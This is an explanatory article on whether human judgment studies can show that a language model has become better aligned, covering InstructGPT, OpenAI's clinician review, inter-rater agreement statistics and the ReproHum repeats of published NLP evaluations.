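# The reliability of human judgment studies used to show that an AI model has become better aligned

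## How human ratings come to support a claim of better alignment

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. When a company releases a new model, it often claims that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it behaves more as its makers or users intend. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from human judgment studies, in which raters read outputs from both models and judge them. The raters may be paid crowd workers, specialists or the researchers themselves. The researchers then combine the judgments into a score or a ranking.

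Alignment has no single agreed definition, so each study has to choose one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) provides a common starting point, defining an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system attempts the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, and a harmless one avoids offence and declines to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues call these criteria ambiguous and partly subjective, and expect them to conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful.

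In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI adopted the criteria "helpful, honest and harmless" but could not test honesty directly. That would have required comparing a model's output with what the model believes, which they had no way to find out. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements are correct. Raters have the same limitation, since they see only outputs. A finding that a newer model is "better aligned" therefore means only that these raters, using this definition, found less fault with its outputs on these prompts than with another model's, and the newer model may still be far from aligned.

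### The steps of a study

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they had trained on human feedback, and many later studies used their evaluation as a template. More recently, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared two later OpenAI models, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Both studies followed the same seven steps.

1. The researchers choose prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, and left out customers whose requests had gone into training. Yuan and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts at random from ChatGPT traffic, concentrating on illicit behaviour.

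2. Each model answers every prompt. A prompt with its two outputs can then serve as one item, the unit that a rater judges. In other designs the item is a single output.

3. The researchers define the criterion, the quality under judgment. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. Narrower yes-or-no questions replaced it, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class. Yuan and colleagues deliberately withheld OpenAI's safety policy, so that raters would apply their own sense of risk. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers mostly left it to their crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

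4. They recruit raters. For InstructGPT this meant about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI picked partly for their agreement with its own researchers on sensitive content and on rankings of outputs.

5. The raters give their judgments, either as absolute ratings (each output on its own, on a scale or as yes or no) or as pairwise comparisons (which of two outputs is better). Yuan and colleagues collected both: a safety rating from 0 to 3 for each output, and a choice of the more helpful one. They hid the models' names and shuffled the order.

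6. The researchers combine the judgments. Yuan and colleagues had three to five people judge each comparison and counted a rating of 2 or 3 as safe. Ouyang and colleagues, to save money, had only one contractor label most comparisons.

7. They compare the models, usually by the share of acceptable outputs or by the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output.

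Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The raters who had also supplied training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of judgments, close to the 73% that OpenAI found among raters of summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because the model may have picked up their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues addressed this by hiring a second group who had contributed no training data and had taken no screening test. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT about as often as the people who had trained it did.

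It is less clear how much of the 85% concerns harm. Raters' final instructions were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, although the order had been the reverse during training. But customers' requests involved sexual content, violence and harmful advice too rarely for Ouyang and colleagues to find significant differences between models. The measurable gains were in following instructions, respecting stated constraints, responding appropriately for a customer assistant and not making things up. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had aligned the model mostly with the preferences of their own raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

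### OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an early October update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, that was meant to improve its responses to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. Compared with GPT-4o, an older model, they found 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms (n=677), 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide (n=630), and 42% fewer in those that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot (n=507). The three counts add up to 1,814, so n most likely stands for responses, including those from older models.

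*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form on which researchers can record a study in enough detail for others to compare or repeat it. An outsider who tries to answer some of its main questions about the clinicians' review is left with many gaps.

| Question on the form | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| How many outputs per model? | Totals for each topic, with no split between models |
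| How did the researchers select the items? | They looked for cases likely to draw undesired responses; OpenAI does not name the models they used to find them |
| How many raters, and with what training? | More than 170 clinicians did at least one of four jobs, of which rating was one; no count of raters and no account of training |
| What do raters see? | Nothing, so it is unclear whether they knew which model had written a response |
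| What exact definition and question do raters get? | The labels "desirable" and "undesirable", without the wording of the rubric |
| How do the researchers combine judgments? | Nothing on how they assigned raters to responses, or on how they settled disagreements |
| How large and how certain is the effect? | Relative reductions, without base rates or intervals |
| How well do raters agree? | 71–77%, with no breakdown by topic |

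OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement of the same date, reports scores from automated graders, which are language models that judge outputs in place of people. It includes none of the clinicians' results and does not supply the other missing information.

Of these omissions the base rate is probably the most serious. If $p_{old}$ and $p_{new}$ are the two models' shares of undesired responses, a reduction of 39% means that

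$$1 - \frac{p_{new}}{p_{old}} = 0.39.$$

A 39% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 30.5% or from 10% to 6.1%. The first would spare far more users a bad response and would rest on firmer evidence. Suppose that half of the 677 responses came from each model and that the judgments were independent of one another. With a base rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values consistent with the data, runs from a reduction of about 26% to one of about 50%. With a base rate of 10%, it runs from a reduction of 64% to an increase of 3%, so the study could not rule out that nothing had changed. Since OpenAI picked conversations that tend to provoke failures, a base rate as low as 10% seems unlikely, and chance alone is a poor explanation for three reductions of this size. Still, readers have to guess the base rate, which OpenAI must have had to calculate the percentages.

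The same result can look larger or smaller depending on how it is reported. Yuan and colleagues report that raters judged 85% of o3's answers safe and 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a gain of five percentage points. In the style of the October report, this would be a one-third cut in unsafe answers, from 15% to 10%.

Choosing hard cases can also tilt a comparison. If researchers collect prompts on which an old model failed, some of those failures will have been due to chance. Any other model will tend to look better on these prompts, and so will the old model if it answers them again. According to the addendum, OpenAI built its new automated tests around cases that its existing models were not handling well. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians judged responses to the same cases, or whether GPT-4o's failures helped to pick them. If both were true, part of the 39–52% would be due to how the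 cases were chosen.

Using GPT-4o as the older model also makes it impossible to tell from the clinicians' figures how much of the improvement came from the October update and how much from the earlier move to GPT-5. ChatGPT's default was already a version of GPT-5 by mid-August, and OpenAI's headline figure, a reduction of 65–80% in responses that fall short, uses that August version as its baseline.

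OpenAI describes the graders as independent clinicians, but the more than 170 clinicians who helped with the work also wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts and advised on the general approach. If some of them later rated the new model, they were judging how well it followed their own advice, a risk that OpenAI's researchers had described in 2019. A separate group of raters, like the one Ouyang and colleagues hired, would have avoided this problem.

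OpenAI calls the clinicians' agreement of 71–77% "fair". This is percent agreement, the share of responses on which raters reached the same conclusion, with no correction for matches that occur by chance. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) shows that experts can disagree even when they share a rubric. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors, after a 90-minute session practising with the rubric. Reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or error. The ICC was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and responses about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most. They used a five-point scale, while OpenAI's clinicians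 chose between two labels, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

### Reliability and validity

All these doubts are about measurement, and the terms for describing them are older than AI. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, illustrates some of these terms with a neck ring in the British Museum. The museum has seven readings of the ring's weight, taken up to thirty years apart, which range from 87.2 to 92 grams.

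*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when it is made again. It is broader than *repeatability*, which is how close the readings are when the same person repeats the same procedure with the same equipment within a short time. In 2021, for example, a member of staff weighed the ring twice on the same pocket scales and read 87.47 and 87.37 grams. *Reproducibility* is how close the readings are when some condition changes. When the same person used bench scales instead, both readings were 88.1 grams. Belz argues that neither repeatability nor reproducibility means much until someone has listed which conditions stayed the same and which changed.

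*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines *validity* as whether an instrument captures what it is claimed to measure. As far as the museum's records show, two of the seven readings date from before a conservation treatment in 1991, and both are 92 grams. The treatment removed dirt and corrosion, and every later reading is about four or five grams lower. For anyone who wanted the weight of the ring without its dirt, 92 grams was reliable but wrong. Weighing the dirty ring a hundred times would not have helped, because the error was systematic, and only random errors shrink as measurements accumulate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction from the social sciences to the evaluation of AI.

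In a human judgment study, the measuring instrument is the combination of prompts, wording, raters and arithmetic. OpenAI's result would be repeatable if the same clinicians found the same reduction when judging the same responses a week later. It would be reproducible if other clinicians, or another laboratory using fresh prompts, also found it. Its validity depends on whether the label "undesired" covers everything that matters in such a conversation, and on whether people in distress fare better when the model gives fewer undesired responses. A model's responses could also be labelled "desirable" because they adopt phrases that clinicians like.

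A claim that one model is better than another is in one respect more reliable than a score, because many errors affect both models equally. A strict rater, for example, gives both models lower scores without changing which ranks higher. The ranking can change when a choice affects the two models differently, even in a careful study. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave high marks for "boundaries" only to responses that reminded the user that they came from an AI and not from a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are defensible, but a new model that had learned to add the reminder and referred users to a professional less often could be rated better than the old one by the first psychiatrist and worse by the second. So at each of the seven steps, it is worth asking whether another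 defensible choice could have reversed the result and, if none could, whether the result is about alignment at all.

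## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Researchers usually support a human judgment study by reporting how well its raters agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, such as the 71–77% OpenAI reported for its clinicians, but it is hard to interpret because raters can agree by chance. Two raters who chose between two labels at random, favouring neither, would agree on about half of the items.

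### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction when two raters sort items into categories. If $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to be expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If two raters answer "desirable" on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

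Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of responses, the middle of OpenAI's range. If each calls half of the responses desirable, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.24/0.5, or 0.48. If each calls 80% desirable, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.06/0.32, or 0.19. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.48 is "moderate" and 0.19 is "slight", though *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. Without OpenAI's base rates, readers cannot tell which value is closer to the actual kappa.

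| Per 100 responses | Each rater says "desirable" 50% of the time | Each rater says "desirable" 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "desirable" | 37 | 67 |
| Both say "undesirable" | 37 | 7 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| One rater's "undesirable" labels that the other confirms | 37 of 50 (74%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gwet's AC1 (explained below) | 0.48 | 0.62 |

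The lower kappa matters because OpenAI's study was counting undesirable responses. When these are the minority and one clinician judges a response undesirable, there is only a 35% chance that a second clinician will agree (fourth row).

Fleiss's kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two raters, but every item must have the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also works when raters skip items or use a numerical scale, where small disagreements can count less than large ones. Its formula is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from random labelling. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) reports Krippendorff's advice to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. Judgments about values can fall far below these thresholds.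 In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025), 80 people judged whether questions put to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, and alpha was 0.21.

### The dispute over kappa

Raters can agree on most items and still have a kappa close to zero, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04.

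Zec and colleagues recommend AC1, a statistic that Kilem Gwet designed to avoid the paradox. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. For two labels, this term is $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of items that receive the first label. It cannot exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one label comes to dominate. AC1 therefore rises from 0.48 to 0.62 in the worked example, while kappa falls. AC1 was 0.88 for the clinical trials.

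The argument for AC1 is that raters guess mainly on difficult items, whereas kappa's chance term treats every judgment as a possible guess. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested this by asking more than 300 people to pick out the longest bar on a screen. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing, and therefore the true reliability. Across 384 rating sessions assembled from these judgments, kappa was on average about 31 points too low and AC1 about 4 points too high. In the most lopsided sessions, where one answer was correct 99% of the time, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Plain percent agreement was 13 points too high on average, but it tracked the differences between sessions best.

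These results may not carry over to a search for rare failures. The researchers created the lopsided sessions by resampling judgments afterwards, so their raters probably never had the chance to slip into giving one answer by habit, as a clinician might after reading thirty acceptable responses. AC1 can also be high when raters agree only by chance. If two raters each pick 95% of responses at random to label "desirable", they will agree on about 90% of them. Kappa is then 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.90.

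The clinical trials show the same weakness. One evaluator marked no trials as "community", and the other two marked four and six. If all three agreed on 84% of the trials, those two marked only one trial in common. The evaluators hardly agreed on which trials were the unusual ones, so a kappa near zero describes their agreement fairly.

Kraus and Kroll's study is closer to AI safety, although its two "raters" were programs for blocking controversial questions. The programs gave the same verdict on 87% of 7,795 questions, with a kappa of 0.09. Their published counts give an AC1 of 0.85. That figure would mislead anyone choosing between the programs, because one flagged 1,052 questions and the other 87, and both flagged only 64 of the 1,075 that at least one of them flagged.

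For a study of harmful or undesired outputs, then, kappa's sensitivity to the rarer label is mostly an advantage. Publishing the four counts behind kappa, as Kraus and Kroll did, would be better still, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

In pairwise comparisons, kappa also depends on how researchers code the raters' choices. Suppose two raters agree on 74% of comparisons and each prefers the new model 80% of the time. If the order of the answers is shuffled, each rater picks the first answer about half the time, so coding the choices as "first" and "second" gives a kappa of 0.48. Coding the same choices as "new" and "old" gives 0.19. The first value measures how much more the raters agree than they would by tossing coins, and the second measures how much they agree on which comparisons the old model won, beyond what their general preference for the new one would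 produce by chance. Raters can therefore clearly prefer the new model overall while agreeing little about which comparisons it lost.

### One rating and an average of many

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers often use the ICC:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{items}}{\sigma^2_{items} + \sigma^2_{raters} + \sigma^2_{error}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{items}$ is the variance from real differences between items, $\sigma^2_{raters}$ is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{error}$ is the remaining variance.

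The ICC has its own version of the kappa paradox. Suppose the items contribute a variance of 1, and raters and error together contribute another 1, so the ICC is 0.5. If the next model's answers are more uniformly good and the items' variance falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.2, even though the raters are just as careful. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026) probably had this problem. Three neurosurgeons rated 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery, and 77% of their accuracy ratings were the highest possible. The ICC for accuracy was 0.25. With so few poor answers to tell apart from good ones, any group of surgeons would have had difficulty reaching a high ICC.

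That 0.25 describes a single surgeon's rating. Kara and Işık compared the chatbots on the average of all three, whose ICC was 0.50. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures. If a single rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

A single-rating ICC of 0.2 gives 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, for an average of three raters. Reaching 0.8 takes 16 raters.

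The formula works well in practice. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) twice repeated a well-known study in which people scored 353 pairs of words for similarity, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. Reliability between the two repeats was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the formula's prediction of about 0.95. Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers who use averages commonly report only the reliability of single ratings, which understates the reliability of their data, and recommend publishing both figures.

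They knew of no such formula for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, which are often used to decide whether an output is harmful. Researchers who use votes would have to collect a second set of votes and compare the outcomes, or approximate this by resampling the votes they have.

Averaging ratings does not reduce the disagreement between individual raters. With 16 raters per response, the average may have a reliability of 0.8, so another 16 people from the same pool would produce similar averages. How much the average means depends on why the raters disagree.

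### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

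Participants repeated their first choice 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had rated it "much better", and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had rated it "slightly better". The researchers responded by testing their models only on the "much better" judgments. The sample is small, so the gap could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. Not every changed answer was a reversal, since participants could also answer "about the same".

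These people were judging answers to their own questions, so probably no one knew better what they wanted. Leaving ties aside, if a person prefers one answer in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time, they will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Two people with identical preferences who make this mistake equally often will also agree 68% of the time. Raters could therefore agree only about 70% of the time even if they all had the same preferences. Clinicians who apply a rubric may well be more consistent, but OpenAI reports no repeat test that would show it.

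People may be more consistent when they describe texts than when they choose between them. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating a score on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same one of two texts again, and the average change was a third of a point or less.

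### Error, values or no preference

Kraus and Kroll argue that when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, as in judging whether a remark is sexist, much of their disagreement is information about the people the system will serve, and researchers should keep it. Many researchers instead treat disagreement as error, assuming that every item has a correct label that a majority vote or a discussion among the raters will recover. Kraus and Kroll accept this assumption for questions of plain fact, such as how often a name occurs in a document. They also warn against forcing agreement with rigid rules, and retell the story of a study of television violence whose raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series.

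Collecting more ratings brings the result closer to the truth if raters disagree only because of error. But if they disagree because their values differ, more ratings give a more precise estimate of what this pool of raters prefers on average, and a new model judged better aligned may be better by the majority's standards and worse by a minority's.

Both views assume that raters have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often do not. Their main target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind InstructGPT, but they extend the argument to the evaluation of models. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people, when asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers *non-attitudes* and distinguish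 them from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever is on their minds. For instance, one person rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. That person may have been thinking of the reply's balance the first time and its evasiveness the second.

Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two collections of human judgments, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In the most extreme case, a rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points even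 though the researchers judged that the two requests meant the same thing.

This is good evidence that people's ratings are unstable, but weaker evidence about the cause. The 57% is a share of cases selected for their inconsistency, so it does not measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of the content. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, but a bored rater, or one who had just seen a much better or worse reply, could have produced the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. That makes it less likely that carelessness explains all the inconsistencies, but it does not show what caused any particular one.

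Ghafouri and colleagues also conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive, so inconsistency does not simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a rule for excluding inconsistent raters can change which content a study counts as harmful.

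To separate these explanations, researchers need more than one judgment from the same person. They can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or ask about a related case.

| Why raters disagree | Same rater, same item, some days later | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | Answers vary | Mistakes on items with an obvious answer; fewer after practice or shorter sessions |
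| Different values | Answers stay the same | Each rater takes the same side on related items and under other wordings |
| Different readings of the criterion | Answers stay the same | Raters explain the criterion differently in interviews; they disagree less once the definition is clearer |
| No settled preference | Answers vary | Attentive raters change their answers with the wording or order; many choose "no opinion" if they can |

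Having raters judge the same items again cannot show whether they disagree because they hold different values or because they interpret the criterion differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" can both be perfectly consistent. Researchers have to ask raters how they interpreted the criterion.

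OpenAI's figure of 71–77% agreement between clinicians would be much easier to interpret if each clinician had labeled even a small set of responses twice. If clinicians matched their own earlier labels 95% of the time but a colleague's label only 74% of the time, most of their disagreement would come from stable differences in judgment, and OpenAI would need to explain whose standard it had adopted. If they matched their own earlier labels only 74% of the time, the agreement figures would be no evidence that they held different views.

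## What happened when published human evaluations were repeated

Agreement between raters measures how consistently the people in one study judged. Repeating the study is the direct way to find out whether another group would reach the same conclusion. Researchers in natural language processing have done this several dozen times since 2020. Most of the repeats come from ReproHum, a project that researchers in Aberdeen and Dublin ran with partner laboratories around the world. The raters in these repeats judged summaries, paraphrases and other short texts produced by various programs. The results bear on alignment only indirectly, but they show how much a finding can change when little other than the raters is different.

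### Finding studies to repeat

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ReproHum team looked for evaluations to repeat. The team started with 177 papers that mentioned human evaluation, published between 2018 and 2022 at the field's main conference or in a related journal. They excluded papers that reported no new evaluation, and evaluations that would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments or needed specialists such as doctors, which left 116 papers. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough information to repeat the evaluation, and 59 did not make clear how many raters took part. The team wrote to each paper's authors. Only 39% replied, and many of those could not help, most often because the person who ran the study had moved on and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with full details for 20 experiments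 from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked whether their first sample was unusual by drawing another 20 papers at random, and again found that only 5% published enough detail for their evaluations to be repeated. Authors who answered the team's emails and still had their files were probably more careful than average, so the repeats may make the field look more reproducible than it is.

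The team originally planned to select experiments that differed in the number of raters, the difficulty of the task and the raters' training, have two laboratories repeat each one exactly, and change the conditions in later rounds. Twenty experiments were too few to cover the combinations of these factors, and five of the six the team picked had flaws in how the researchers had run or reported them. Exact repetition makes little sense when the original contains mistakes, so the team decided to standardise and correct each experiment before two laboratories ran the same version. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, add that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences in how people carry it out. Laboratories that repeated the same experiment did not discuss it with each other.

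Most results came from shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem and publish together. The series ran as ReproGen in 2021 and 2022 and as ReproNLP from 2023 to 2025. At ReproGen 2022, teams could repeat an evaluation from the organisers' list or one of their own. ReproNLP added a track for ReproHum's experiments, which soon supplied nearly all the results. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports on six experiments, each repeated by two laboratories. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) adds nine more from ReproHum's partners, and the 2025 event added eight repeats of six experiments.

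Early repeats reproduced the original results poorly. Belz and colleagues reviewed the repeats from ReproGen and a predecessor and found that none ranked the systems in the original order on every criterion.

### Four kinds of result

Teams used to decide for themselves whether a repeat had succeeded, which made their verdicts hard to compare. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) replaces the verdict with a measurement for each of four types of result.

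| Type | Example | How to compare two studies |
|---|---|---|
| I: a single score | One system's average readability | CV* |
| II: a set of scores | The averages of all the systems | Correlation |
| III: labels | "Error" or "no error" for each output | Kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, treating each study as one rater |
| IV: a finding | System A is better than system B | Share of system pairs that come out in the same order |

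A claim that a new model is better aligned than an old one is a Type IV result. Such a claim ranks only one pair of models, so a repeat evaluation either confirms the order or does not.

CV* comes from the same paper by Belz as the museum's neck ring. It expresses the spread of repeated scores as a percentage of their mean:

$$\text{CV*} = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ is their mean and $s^*$ is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Suppose a system scores 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, then 3.85 when the evaluation is repeated.

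1. Shift both scores so that the scale starts at 0, which gives 3.71 and 2.85. Without this step, a scale from 1 to 5 would produce lower values than the same scale labelled 0 to 4.
2. Take the standard deviation, 0.608, and divide it by 0.7979, the correction for two scores. The result is 0.762.
3. Divide by the mean, 3.28, to get 0.232.
4. Multiply by 1 + 1/8, or 1.125, and then by 100. CV* is 26.

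For two scores, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV* is very nearly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean (0.86/3.28 is 26.2%). In the 2025 overview, Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They base these bands on what repeats have achieved so far, so an evaluation with a "good" value may still be too imprecise for a particular decision.

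### Six experiments from 2025

The six experiments in the 2025 overview come from papers published in 2021 and 2022 by Hosking and Lapata, Bai et al., Yao et al., Reif et al., August et al., and Gu et al. Two laboratories repeated the experiments from Hosking and Lapata and from Gu et al., and one laboratory repeated each of the others.

| Original study | Criterion | Judgment | Raters in each repeat | Mean CV* | System pairs in the original order |
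|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and Lapata | Paraphrase keeps the meaning | Better of two | 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Bai and colleagues | Informative summary | Best and worst of four | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Yao and colleagues | Readable question and answer | 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Rewritten sentence keeps the meaning | 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
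| August and colleagues | Definition is free of factual errors | Yes or no | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |
| Gu and colleagues | Overall quality of a summary | Better of two | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |

The first two repeats came very close to the original results. On Hosking and Lapata's scale from −100 to +100, the leading system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repeats. The weakest scored −39 in the original, and −46 and −45 in the repeats.

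In the repeat of Yao and colleagues' study, every score fell by between 0.57 and 0.94 points, but the systems' ranking stayed the same. Their system led its rival by 0.63 points in the original and by 0.71 in the repeat. The new raters were stricter, which doesn't distort the comparison as long as the same people judge both systems. Comparing scores across the two studies would have wrongly put the rival ahead, because the new raters gave Yao and colleagues' system 3.85 and the original raters gave the rival 4.08. A developer who has new raters judge this year's model but reuses last year's score for the old one risks the same error. A different team had already repeated this experiment in 2024, and Belz and Thomson give a CV* of only 4.79 for that repeat. "Medium reproducibility" therefore describes a particular pair of studies, and a second repeat may change the grade.

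When Reif and colleagues' evaluation was repeated, only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their original ranking. This is partly because five of the six systems had originally scored between 85.3 and 90.3 out of 100, with two exactly tied, so small changes were enough to reorder them. But the system called Paraphrase fell from first, with a score of 90, to last, with 46, which close scores cannot explain. Paraphrase was in five of the nine pairs that changed.

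Of the six experiments, August and colleagues' comes closest to testing a component of alignment, because alignment is usually taken to include truthfulness. Two raters checked three systems' definitions of scientific terms for factual errors and could look things up online. In the original, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions. In the repeat, they did so in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the fourfold difference between the best and worst systems disappeared. At least one rater found an error in 38%, 52% and 86% of the definitions in the original, and in 78% for all three systems in the repeat.

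Rater agreement can also be calculated from these two counts. If both raters object to 16% of definitions and at least one objects to 38%, they disagree on 22%. Averaged over the systems, percent agreement was 80% in the original and 76% in the repeat. If the two raters in each pair objected about equally often, kappa was roughly 0.60 and 0.47, respectively. Each pair agreed reasonably well (percent agreement for OpenAI's clinicians was 71–77%), yet one pair found large differences between the systems and the other found none. Good agreement within a study therefore does not ensure that other raters would reach the same conclusion.

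Gu and colleagues compared their summariser, MemSum, with an older one, NeuSum. Raters gave the better summary rank 1 and the other rank 2, or gave both rank 1 if they were the same. MemSum's average rank was better in the original evaluation (1.38 against 1.57) and in the first repeat (1.27 against 1.33), but worse in the second (1.49 against 1.46). By the Type IV measure, the first repeat confirmed the finding and the second contradicted it.

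The average ranks also show how often each system was preferred, because a system's average exceeds 1 by the share of comparisons it lost. MemSum won 57% of comparisons and lost 38% in the original study, a lead of 19 percentage points. It won 33% and lost 27% in the first repeat, a lead of 6 points, and won 46% and lost 49% in the second, a deficit of 3 points. The two repeats are closer to each other than either is to the original, and both suggest that the original overstated MemSum's advantage. The first repeat also implies ties in 40% of comparisons, against 5% in the other two studies, so its raters or researchers probably handled ties differently. A count of confirmed and contradicted findings leaves out these details and records only a success for the 6-point lead and a failure for the 3-point deficit.

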